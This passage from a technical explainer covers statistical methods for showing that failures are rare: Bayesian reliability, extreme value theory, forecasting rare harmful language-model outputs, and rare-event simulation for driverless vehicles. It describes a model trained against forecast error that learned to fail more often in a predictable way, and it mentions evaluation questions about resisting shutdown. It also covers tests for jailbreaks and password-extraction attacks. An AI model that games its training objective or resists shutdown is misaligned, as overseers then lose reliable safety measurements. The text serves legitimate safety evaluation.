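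A single death during testing would raise the classical requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million. Under the conservative method, the developer who started at 90% confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The worst prior now gives a 90% probability that the cars are almost perfect, with one death per million billion miles, the best rate that Zhao and colleagues consider achievable. Cars that good would almost never kill anyone, so under this prior a death is strong evidence that the tested cars are unsafe.

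The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest probability that software will survive its next m demands, given its test record. After a test without failures, the worst case for that claim is a failure rate low enough to go undetected in the test but high enough to cause a failure in the next m demands. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another can only make the result too optimistic.

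### The probability of perfection

Even a system with a very low failure rate will fail if it is used for long enough. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, calculated the chance that three types of system would get through their service lives without failing.

| System | Uses over its service life | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
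|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 demands | 94% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Critical system in 400 airliners | 3.6 million flights | Practically 0% | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion trips | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 5% |

For a 90% chance of no failures in the cars, the rate would have to be about one in 28 billion trips. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take 85 billion clean trips. Bertolino and Strigini proposed a different kind of evidence, the probability that the software has no dangerous faults at all:

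P(no failures in T uses) = P(perfect) + P(faulty) × P(no failures in T uses, if faulty)

The first term does not shrink as T grows, so software with a 90% probability of perfection has at least a 90% chance of surviving any amount of use. Littlewood introduced the idea of a probability of perfection. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes how it connects software verification, where the goal is correctness, with safety assessment, which requires probabilities.

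Testing can then raise the guarantee. Suppose software with a 90% probability of perfection before testing passes as many demands in testing as it will face in service. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, it has at least a 97% chance of completing that service without failure. If the service is ten times as long as the test, the chance is still at least 93%, compared with 9% for an assessor who starts with no knowledge.

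Such confidence in perfection is plausible only for unusual software. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a very short, extensively checked program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. Another is a program mathematically proven not to fail in one particular way. Assessors would still need statistics on how often similar programs, checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of faults, and hardly anyone was collecting them. A driverless car's neural networks are too complex for such a claim, but a simple emergency-stop monitor might qualify.

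A high probability of perfection does not indicate how badly the software would behave if it had a fault. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and one realistic test could have revealed it. Testing is therefore worthwhile even when it cannot show that the software meets the required failure rate.

### When the assumptions fail

All these methods assume that the test matches the operational profile, the system stays the same, the trials are independent and someone notices every failure.

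An operational profile can be wrong in a single detail. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never appeared in the old environment but occasionally occurs in the new one, years of failure-free operation would not have revealed a fault in that mode. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors jammed the signal. After release, such a mismatch shows up as failures concentrated in situations that the test rarely or never included. Developers can look for it earlier by comparing the mix of test inputs with logs from real use. If 1% of an assistant's requests are in languages that its test left out, the assistant could fail on every one of them even if the test put an upper bound of three in a million on its failure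 rate.

Any change to the system puts the earlier evidence in doubt. Daniels and Tudor point out that running for 10,000 hours without a failure is different from running for 10,000 hours while fixing ten faults. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence carries over when a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death receives an update. If the developer is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no more test miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the developer is 90% confident that the old version met its goal but has no such direct confidence in the new one. A harmful update would cause a jump in failures after its release, but when failures are rare, the jump might take years to detect.

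Trials are not independent if the software carries something over from one to the next. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a counter that works 65,535 times and then overflows. They also describe a program that mishandles February 29. If started on March 1, 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would miss both faults. Failures suggest dependence if they cluster in time or follow a certain number of uses or hours since the last restart. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which one failure can change the chance that the next run fails. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can make a significant difference.

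If graders notice only half of all failures, the bound after a clean test doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If they cannot recognize a certain kind of failure, the test gives no bound on it. Evidence of missed failures may come from user complaints, accident reports or a second grader who checks a sample of the passes. Ladkin adds that one failure can hide another, so a log of every visible problem may still be incomplete.

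### The dispute over "proven in use"

A "proven in use" claim is a request that an assessor accept software because it has already run for a long time without trouble. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 sets out the statistics for such claims and recommends them for operating systems in particular. The aviation standard DO-178C offers no guidance on software reliability models because their results were not trusted when it was written. Companies have nevertheless pressed for permission to use off-the-shelf and open-source software in safety-critical systems based on its service record.

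Daniels and Tudor argue that most of these claims misuse statistics, because the chance of failure changes with the software's internal state and its surroundings. They would make an exception for software such as a simple safety interlock that has no memory. Rushby defends the use of failure rates for software in general, with the familiar argument that the circumstances that trigger a bug arise at random.

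Ladkin accepts the mathematics but rejects many of its applications, including the annex's recommendation for operating systems. In one scenario, a company has 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it for a SIL 3 function, for which 30 million would be enough. The company could count each session, from start-up to shutdown, as one trial. It would then have to show that future sessions will have the same mix of inputs as past ones, although probably no two sessions have ever received exactly the same sequence. Ladkin considers showing this close to infeasible. The statistics work much better for a reactor protection system that returns to the same initial state after every demand.

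Daniels and Tudor prefer mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, backed by testing. They also cite a record of nearly 30 years in which no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. Citing this record is itself a proven-in-use argument, applied to a development standard instead of a program. The record also leaves out cases in which the requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as Daniels and Tudor acknowledge, the software did what its requirements specified.

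The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept statistics for simple functions that start afresh on each run but distrust them for complex software that retains state between runs.

### Applying the methods to machine learning

Researchers have recently begun to adapt these methods to machine-learned components. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either accepts a driverless car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. In their invented example, it makes 50,000 decisions and fails twice in each way.

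A less detailed log might record that four failures occurred but not their types. Salako and Muhammad found that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor assumes the worst about the missing information. It is also difficult to know which decisions were failures. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether there would have been a crash without the braking. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened, and the method does not account for errors in their judgments.

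Language models make some of the assumptions easier to satisfy. A developer can give every trial the same starting point by opening a new conversation, and can run many conversations at once. An agent that remembers earlier tasks, however, doesn't start every trial from the same point. Grading becomes a problem at low failure rates. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion failure-free trials, and a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would leave 300,000 responses for people to check.

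The number of trials can also be misleading. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts and generates 1,000 variations of each. If all the variations of a prompt pass or fail together, a million clean results support an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 1,000, not 3 in a million.

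## Extrapolating from near misses to failures not yet seen

A pass/fail test gives the same upper confidence bound whether the system passed easily or barely. Suppose two driverless cars each make 10,000 left turns without a collision. One always stays at least three seconds from a collision, while the other comes within half a second of one 40 times. The rule of three gives both cars a bound of about 3 collisions in 10,000 turns, although the second car looks far more dangerous.

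Engineers can tell the two cars apart with a graded measure, which records how close each trial came to failure. For vehicles, a common choice is time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For language models, it can be the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer. Two prompts may both produce a harmless answer when run once, even if that chance is one in a billion for the first and one in 50 for the second. If near misses become rarer in a regular way as they get closer to failure, engineers can extend the pattern to estimate how often failures that nobody has seen will occur.

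### The mathematics of extremes

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample, and its two main results match two ways of collecting them. The block maxima approach divides the data into blocks, such as days, and keeps the largest value from each. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails, where one value can dwarf all the others. The Weibull family covers tails with a finite upper limit that they approach gradually, and the Gumbel family covers most tails in between, including the normal distribution's. One formula contains all three:

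P(maximum ≤ z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location, s the scale and ξ the shape.

The peaks-over-threshold approach keeps every value above a threshold u, so it doesn't discard the second-worst event of a bad day. Under the same conditions, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem shows that the amount by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

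P(X > u + y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches or compresses the tail. The shape ξ is the same as in the formula for maxima, and it matters most for extrapolation. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential decline. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at u + σ/|ξ|. With σ = 1, the chance that a value above the threshold exceeds it by more than 10 units is 2.8% if ξ is 0.5 and 0.005% if ξ is 0. It is zero if ξ is −0.2, because the tail ends 5 units above the threshold.

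The theorem does not specify the threshold. If the threshold is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few events remain. Analysts usually plot the average excess over the threshold for many possible thresholds, since this plot is a straight line wherever the generalized Pareto formula holds. They also check that the fitted shape parameter stays roughly constant as the threshold rises. Both checks require judgment because real plots are noisy.

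The fitted formula gives a return level, the value that one observation in N exceeds on average. If a share f of all observations lies above the threshold, the return level is

u + (σ/ξ) × [(N × f)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ × ln(N × f) when ξ = 0. Suppose a braking program has to finish within 100 milliseconds. In 10,000 test runs it takes longer than 50 milliseconds 100 times, so f is 1%, and the fitted scale is 2 milliseconds.

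| Shape ξ | Time exceeded once in a million runs | Time exceeded once in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 62 ms | 66 ms |
| 0 | 68 ms | 82 ms |
| 0.1 | 80 ms | 130 ms |

The program easily meets a one-in-a-billion limit in the first two rows and far exceeds it in the last. But with 100 values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so this test could not reliably distinguish the three cases. Halving the standard error would take four times as many values.

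### Predicting crashes from near misses

Road-safety researchers want to predict crashes because observing enough of them takes years. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), an important advance came in 2006, when Songchitruksa and Tarko used extreme value theory to link near misses at urban intersections to right-angle crashes without accident records. According to *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), researchers typically collect near misses from a few hours or days of video. They can also simulate traffic to get near misses for roads that have not been built.

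In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested the simulated version at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated a weekday morning rush hour five times at each intersection and calculated the time to collision for every close encounter. They reversed its sign so that higher values were more dangerous and zero meant a crash. They then fitted the generalized Pareto formula to the near misses, calculated the chance of reaching zero, and scaled it up to a year. Police had recorded 17 crashes at the five intersections over three years, an average of 1.13 per intersection per year.

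The predictions depended heavily on how the simulated drivers behaved. With a standard rule-based driver model at its default settings, the near misses fell into separate clusters instead of forming a smooth tail. At four intersections, the fitted shape parameter was below −1, a range in which the usual fitting method is unreliable, and the forecast for the fifth was zero crashes. Other researchers had obtained useful predictions from the same driver model after calibrating it to each site.

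A machine-learned driver model, trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, did much better. When Liu and colleagues fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the recorded crash rates, with an average error of 0.61 crashes a year. Counting simulated crashes directly was much less accurate, giving 47,304 crashes a year at one intersection instead of 2.67. The model had learned from many near misses but few, if any, crashes.

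Some of the agreement between the forecasts and the crash records may be luck. An intersection with three crashes in three years has a confidence interval from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, wide enough for a forecast to fall inside it easily. At one such intersection, averaging the separate fits gave 1.79 crashes a year, but a single fit to the pooled data from all five hours gave 0.01. At another, the tail of the pooled fit ended about 0.2 seconds short of a collision, so it forecast zero crashes, although police had recorded two. The calculation also treats every hour of the year as a rush hour, and the published formula omits the number of near misses per hour.

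All such predictions assume that near misses and crashes belong on one smooth scale. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes this assumption explicit by treating collisions as the most extreme conflicts. The assumption is reasonable for a driver who usually brakes in time and occasionally brakes a little late. A driver who falls asleep does not brake at all, and thousands of near misses between attentive drivers would contain little information about how often drivers fall asleep. Similarly, a systematic failure that sends a driverless car into a closed lane may not be an extreme version of anything the car normally does.

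### Estimating worst-case execution times

Engineers use the same method to estimate how long a program could take in the worst case. In a real-time system, such as a car's braking controller, a correct answer that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) defines the worst-case execution time as the longest a task can take under any feasible scenario. Test runs may not include that scenario, so some engineers fit a tail distribution to the measured times and use it to estimate longer ones.

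*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a system that tracks human body positions by radar. Its developers timed 10,000 frames in each operating mode and used the generalized Pareto formula to estimate the time that one frame in a million would exceed. The fitted shape parameters ranged from −0.12 to −0.08. Negative values imply that the time has an upper limit, as expected for a program whose loops can run only a fixed number of times. The estimates were 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above the developers' simpler bound, which added 5% to the time that one frame in 1,000 exceeded. The simpler bound was therefore slightly too low for a one-in-a-million target.

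Not every program has a tail this convenient for extrapolation. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) reports that execution times can follow any of the three extreme-value families, and that assuming only one of them can produce unsafe estimates.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Anthropic applied extreme value theory to language models in February 2025. The method starts with test prompts drawn from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment, each with an elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model responds with the behavior being studied. When that behavior is one exact output, developers can calculate p directly instead of sampling responses.

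Each probability then becomes a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises as p rises, from −2.63 at one in a million to 0.37 at 50%, and it has no upper limit as p approaches 1. An extrapolated score therefore always converts back into a valid probability. Extending a straight line through log p could produce a probability above 100%.

The developer ranks the scores and keeps the ten highest. In a test of m prompts, the score in position i has a share of about i/m of the prompts at or above it. If the tail of the scores declines exponentially, which is the ξ = 0 case of the generalized Pareto formula, the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

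log(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

Ordinary least squares gives the slope a, which is negative, and the intercept b. In a deployment of n prompts, the worst prompt should have a score that about one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The developer then converts this score back into a probability with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The score rises by 0.405 when the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is based on the assumption that the score rises by the same amount with each further tenfold increase.

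| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.00 | 0.065 |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 0.21 | 0.45 |

A pass/fail test that ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly find no harmful outputs. Yet the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to produce the harmful output about once in 60 attempts. Many slightly less dangerous prompts add to the risk. If the same line describes them too, running each of the 100,000 prompts once has roughly a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful output.

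### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

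| Quantity forecast | Average error with the ten highest scores | Average error with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts whose probability exceeds a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Some very large misses raised that average, since 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and those underestimates would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on it.

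Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many wordings. A smaller experiment sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In some cases, no test prompt produced the term more than half the time but a later prompt did, and the method predicted 75% of these cases. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, where its average error in estimating the worst case's probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

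None of the tests extrapolated by much more than a factor of 1,000, so they provide no direct evidence that the line stays straight over the millionfold extrapolation from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests. Anthropic expects the method to extend to billions of queries because this requires only a little more distance on a logarithmic plot. The experiments also assumed that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which would not be true of prompts from attackers who adapt.

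### Why forecasts usually run high

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) showed mathematically that the method tends to overpredict even when the tail is perfectly exponential. One reason is that the highest score in a sample lies, on average, further out than where the method plots it, while the tenth-highest lies almost exactly where it should. The fitted scores therefore climb too steeply as the number of prompts grows.

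The bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further. For a deployment 10 times the size of the test, the forecast is on average as high as the worst score expected from a deployment 2.2 times as large as the one being forecast. This multiple rises to 4.6 at 100 times the size of the test and 9.6 at 1,000 times. If the line in the worked example had been fitted to ten scores and had the average bias, its forecast of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts would correspond to a true figure of about 0.5%. The bias is cautious because it makes forecasts too high on average, and it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that only a third of forecasts were too low.

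The shape of the tail can strengthen or reverse the bias. The straight line gives forecasts that are too high if scores are approaching an upper limit, and too low if the tail is heavier than exponential. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on real ChatGPT conversations, using 5,000 to forecast the highest score among 50,000. On average, the forecasts were too high for four measures, including toxicity and response length. They were too low for a fifth, the total improbability of the response's words as measured by a small model.

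### When a test misses a rare group

A more dangerous error occurs when the worst failures come from a group of prompts that the test happens to miss. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual jailbreak that works very well. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of these prompts, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about ten. The ten highest scores in the test then all come from ordinary prompts, and the line predicts only how bad the worst ordinary prompt will be. The general formula for a group that makes up a share g of prompts is

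P(absent from the test but present in deployment) = (1 − g)^m × [1 − (1 − g)^n]

Adding a fixed correction to the forecast cannot solve this problem, because two models can have identical ordinary scores and very different hidden groups.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast. Their method repeatedly splits a pool of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecasts the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error. A model could reduce this error by failing more often in a predictable way, and this happened in an illustrative run that had no protection against it. Before training, the forecast for the worst prompt was 35% and the true figure was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. In the main experiments, they therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise a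 prompt's risk and penalized changes to the model's other behavior.

They tested the method on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained attack text that a program had optimized to extract the password. The forecasts used a test set of 44 prompts to predict the worst result in a deployment set of 891, so the test set usually contained no optimized attacks, while the deployment set contained about three. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training against leaks made the model equally safe, but it reduced the error by a factor of less than 20 and changed the model's behavior on unrelated conversations over 100 times as much as the method did.

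The benefit was much smaller for a model with 8 billion parameters, where the error fell by a factor of 1.4 across three runs. That model's forecasts were better to begin with. In a second setting, where a program had to cross a grid without hitting traps, the new method and ordinary training improved the forecasts about equally, by factors of 14 and 15. After a simple correction to each forecast, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

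The final test used new passwords but the same kinds of attack as in training. The experiments therefore show that developers can make a known rare group more predictable, but not that the training would help with a kind of attack the developers had never thought of.

### Checking an extrapolation

A developer can test a forecast on data it already has. With 10,000 scored prompts, it can fit the line to a random 1,000, predict the worst score among the other 9,000, and repeat this many times. Forecasts that keep missing in the same direction suggest that the tail is curved, which is a good reason not to extrapolate further. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the forecast will hold for a billion requests, because the test extrapolates only ninefold.

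The forecast should also stay about the same when the analysis changes slightly. In Schwarzer and Niekum's conversation data, fitting the line to the top 500 scores instead of the top 10 made the average overprediction for one measure almost six times larger. Other warning signs are disagreement between pooled and separate fits, as at the Leeds intersections, a fitted upper limit that rules out failures that have already happened, and a plot with several separate humps, which suggests a mixture of causes.

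Statistical independence needs its own check. In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) timed software that driverless vehicles use to locate themselves by matching laser scans to a map. The aim was to estimate the time that one run in a billion would exceed. Takano fitted 18 tails, each to 1,000 measurements, and would use a fit only if the measurements were independent and the fit reproduced the slowest 0.1% of its own data.

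The data met neither condition. Correlations between nearby measurements reached 0.74, compared with about 0.03 expected for independent data, and one of the 18 fits did not match its own data. Takano therefore published no one-in-a-billion estimate, even though one of the rejected estimates looked plausible, at 6.5% above the longest time observed.

No check on the fitted tail can reveal a group of inputs that is missing from the data. If a group makes up one prompt in 10,000, random testing needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one from that group, by the rule of three. Developers can list the kinds of input they know about, count the test cases for each, and deliberately search for worse cases. The slowest scan that Takano took from a real drive needed up to 167 milliseconds, but a scan constructed to be slow, within the software's normal rules and settings,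 needed 194.

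## Making rare failures frequent in simulation

Developers can run many more tests in simulation than on the road, and nobody gets hurt when the system fails. The simplest approach is Monte Carlo simulation. A simulator draws each situation at random from a model of normal conditions, runs the system, and records whether it failed. If the true failure rate is p, the relative error of an estimate from N runs, meaning its standard deviation as a share of p, is

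√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10% by direct simulation takes about 100/p runs, enough to produce about 100 failures. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives the example of a rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes a million runs. A rate of one in a million takes 100 million runs, whereas 3 million runs without a failure would be enough to put an upper bound of one in a million on the rate.

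Driving simulators are too slow for 100 million runs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 simulations of a vehicle cutting in front of a driverless truck, which took 26 hours, or 47 seconds per run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the quoted $1.20 an hour.

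### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the simulator so that dangerous situations come up often, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change. Let q(x) be the share of situation x in normal conditions and g(x) its share in the altered simulation. The weight of a run is

w(x) = q(x)/g(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of all runs.

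Suppose another driver runs a red light in one of every 100,000 intersection crossings a car makes, and the car crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is one in a million crossings. The developer changes the simulator so that someone runs the light in half of all crossings, then weights each crash by the real probability of a red-light runner divided by the simulated one, 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 2,000 runs we expect about 1,000 red-light runners and 100 crashes. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.00002 ÷ 2,000, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs to get the same relative error.

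The ideal g(x) would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would equal the failure rate, so a single run would give the exact rate. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that building this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate. Developers can still try to approximate the distribution.

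Long simulations make this harder because a run's weight is the product of one factor for each random choice. If a run consists of 100 choices that the altered simulator made 5% more likely than normal, its weight is about 1/131. If the simulator made each of them 5% less likely, the weight is about 169, more than 20,000 times as large. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that earlier methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions. Its method lets the simulator's changes depend on the current state of the run, and gave more accurate estimates on four test systems.

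### The cross-entropy method

Developers often don't know which situations to make more common. The cross-entropy method finds them in rounds, using a graded measure of danger such as time to collision. The developer chooses a family of adjustable distributions and draws a first batch of situations from normal conditions. The worst few percent of the batch set a temporary threshold. The developer then adjusts the distribution to fit the runs beyond that threshold, by choosing the g that maximizes

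sum of w(x) × log g(x) over those runs

This brings g as close to the ideal distribution for the temporary threshold as the chosen family allows. The next batch, drawn from the adjusted g, contains worse situations, so the temporary threshold rises. Once it reaches the real failure threshold, the developer draws a fresh batch for the final estimate.

Suppose a drone fails when a gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens on one flight in a million. The developer can shift the average gust in the simulator and keep the worst 10% of each batch of simulated flights. With large batches, the rounds go as follows.

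| Round | Average gust in the simulator | Threshold for the next fit | Share of simulated flights that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 (real failure) | 52% |

The final average is 4.95. About 540 more flights from that distribution are enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 10%. This example is far easier than driving because it has only one variable and one way to fail.

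### Splitting

Splitting, or subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Before a car crashes, it may come within three seconds of a collision, then within two, then within one. If F₁, F₂ and so on are these increasingly dangerous levels, then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(failure given the last level)

The developer starts with 1,000 runs from normal conditions and keeps the 100 that came closest to failure. The boundary between those 100 and the rest defines the first level, which a run from normal conditions reaches with a probability of 0.1. The developer then changes each of the 100 situations slightly and runs it again, accepting the change only if the new run is still beyond the boundary. If the change is rejected, the old situation is counted again. A second acceptance rule keeps the situations in their natural proportions. Repeating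 these small changes produces 1,000 situations beyond the first level, and the 100 closest to failure define the second level.

After six levels with a probability of 0.1 each, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs. Reusing the survivors reduces the number of runs to 5,500. The relative error at each level is √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%. If the runs are independent, the six errors combine to √6 × 9.5%, or about 23%. Plain simulation would need 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy. Splitting would need about 32,000 runs to reduce the error to 10%.

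The runs after the first level are not independent, since each situation is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one. If 1,000 of them contain only as much information as 250 independent runs, the overall error rises from 23% to 43%. Zuev demonstrated the method on a problem with a known probability of one in 10 billion, and estimated 1.58 in 10 billion from 9,100 runs.

Splitting needs a score that rises steadily on the way to failure. Engineers originally used it for buildings and bridges in earthquakes, where the sway of a roof is an obvious score. *SCARCE* (2026) describes designing the levels by hand as the method's bottleneck, and notes that jailbreaks of language models have no natural score. Importance sampling needs a different adaptation for text. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* on outputs as rare as one in a billion.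 Driving has usable scores. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers in the industry already use techniques similar to splitting but see the number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

### Simulation studies of driverless vehicles

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated car on a 2-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained the simulated drivers of five other vehicles to imitate real highway traffic. The search could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 numbers that controlled the drivers' behavior. The search learned to box the car in and to make the vehicles behind it about 20% faster.

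The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For one version of the car, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimated rate of 19.8 per million for the rarest event, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain runs gave a standard error of 14.1. But finding the sampling distribution had taken another 500,000 runs. Spending all 600,000 on plain simulation would have reduced the standard error to about 4.5, so for that single estimate the method used more runs than it saved. The method compared better with plain simulation for a car that drove by camera, whose simulations were 15 times slower, because finding the sampling distribution took only 20,000 runs.

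Later work reported much larger savings. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes a *Nature* study by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, who trained virtual drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments. They removed the long uneventful stretches from the training data, so the drivers learned only from situations that mattered for safety. A real car then drove among these virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The researchers reported that the technique could cut the test miles needed by 99.99%.

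*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the current version. At each moment, the simulator takes every move that each nearby vehicle could make and multiplies its natural probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. The estimate uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. The most threatening vehicle then makes its dangerous moves more often than normal, while the others behave naturally. Changing only one vehicle's behavior, and only at critical moments, keeps most factors in the weight equal to one, which limits the problem with long simulations.

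The Michigan researchers tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and published results in *TeraSim* (2025) and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026).

| Study | Simulated trips | Autoware crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TeraSim* | About 6,000 | 4,160 | 1.86 | About 2,200 |
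| Liu, Wang and colleagues | About 3,500 | 3,010 | 3.00 | About 1,000 |

Autoware looks more than twice as good relative to human drivers in the later study, but over half of that improvement comes from using a higher human crash rate for comparison. The tests also revealed specific faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its route and got stuck when another vehicle edged in at a particular position, a fault its developers later fixed.

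These results do not show that the method can measure the crash rate of a very safe car. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so plain simulation could have measured its crash rate with a 10% error in about 33,000 miles. At the human crash rate, where developers of commercial systems need help, the same accuracy would take 33 million miles.

### Searching for failures

A developer looking for faults to fix may not need a failure rate. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing is a method for the second. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to look for the most probable ways an aircraft collision avoidance system could allow a near miss. A program adds disturbances to the simulation and learns by trial and error, earning a higher reward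 when it causes a failure through more likely disturbances.

Warner and colleagues tried this on the commercial truck system, with errors in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position as the disturbances. Plain simulation had produced no collisions in its 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous disturbances found so far, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These collisions were more varied and more probable than those from adaptive stress testing, but each took over 20 times as much computing to find.

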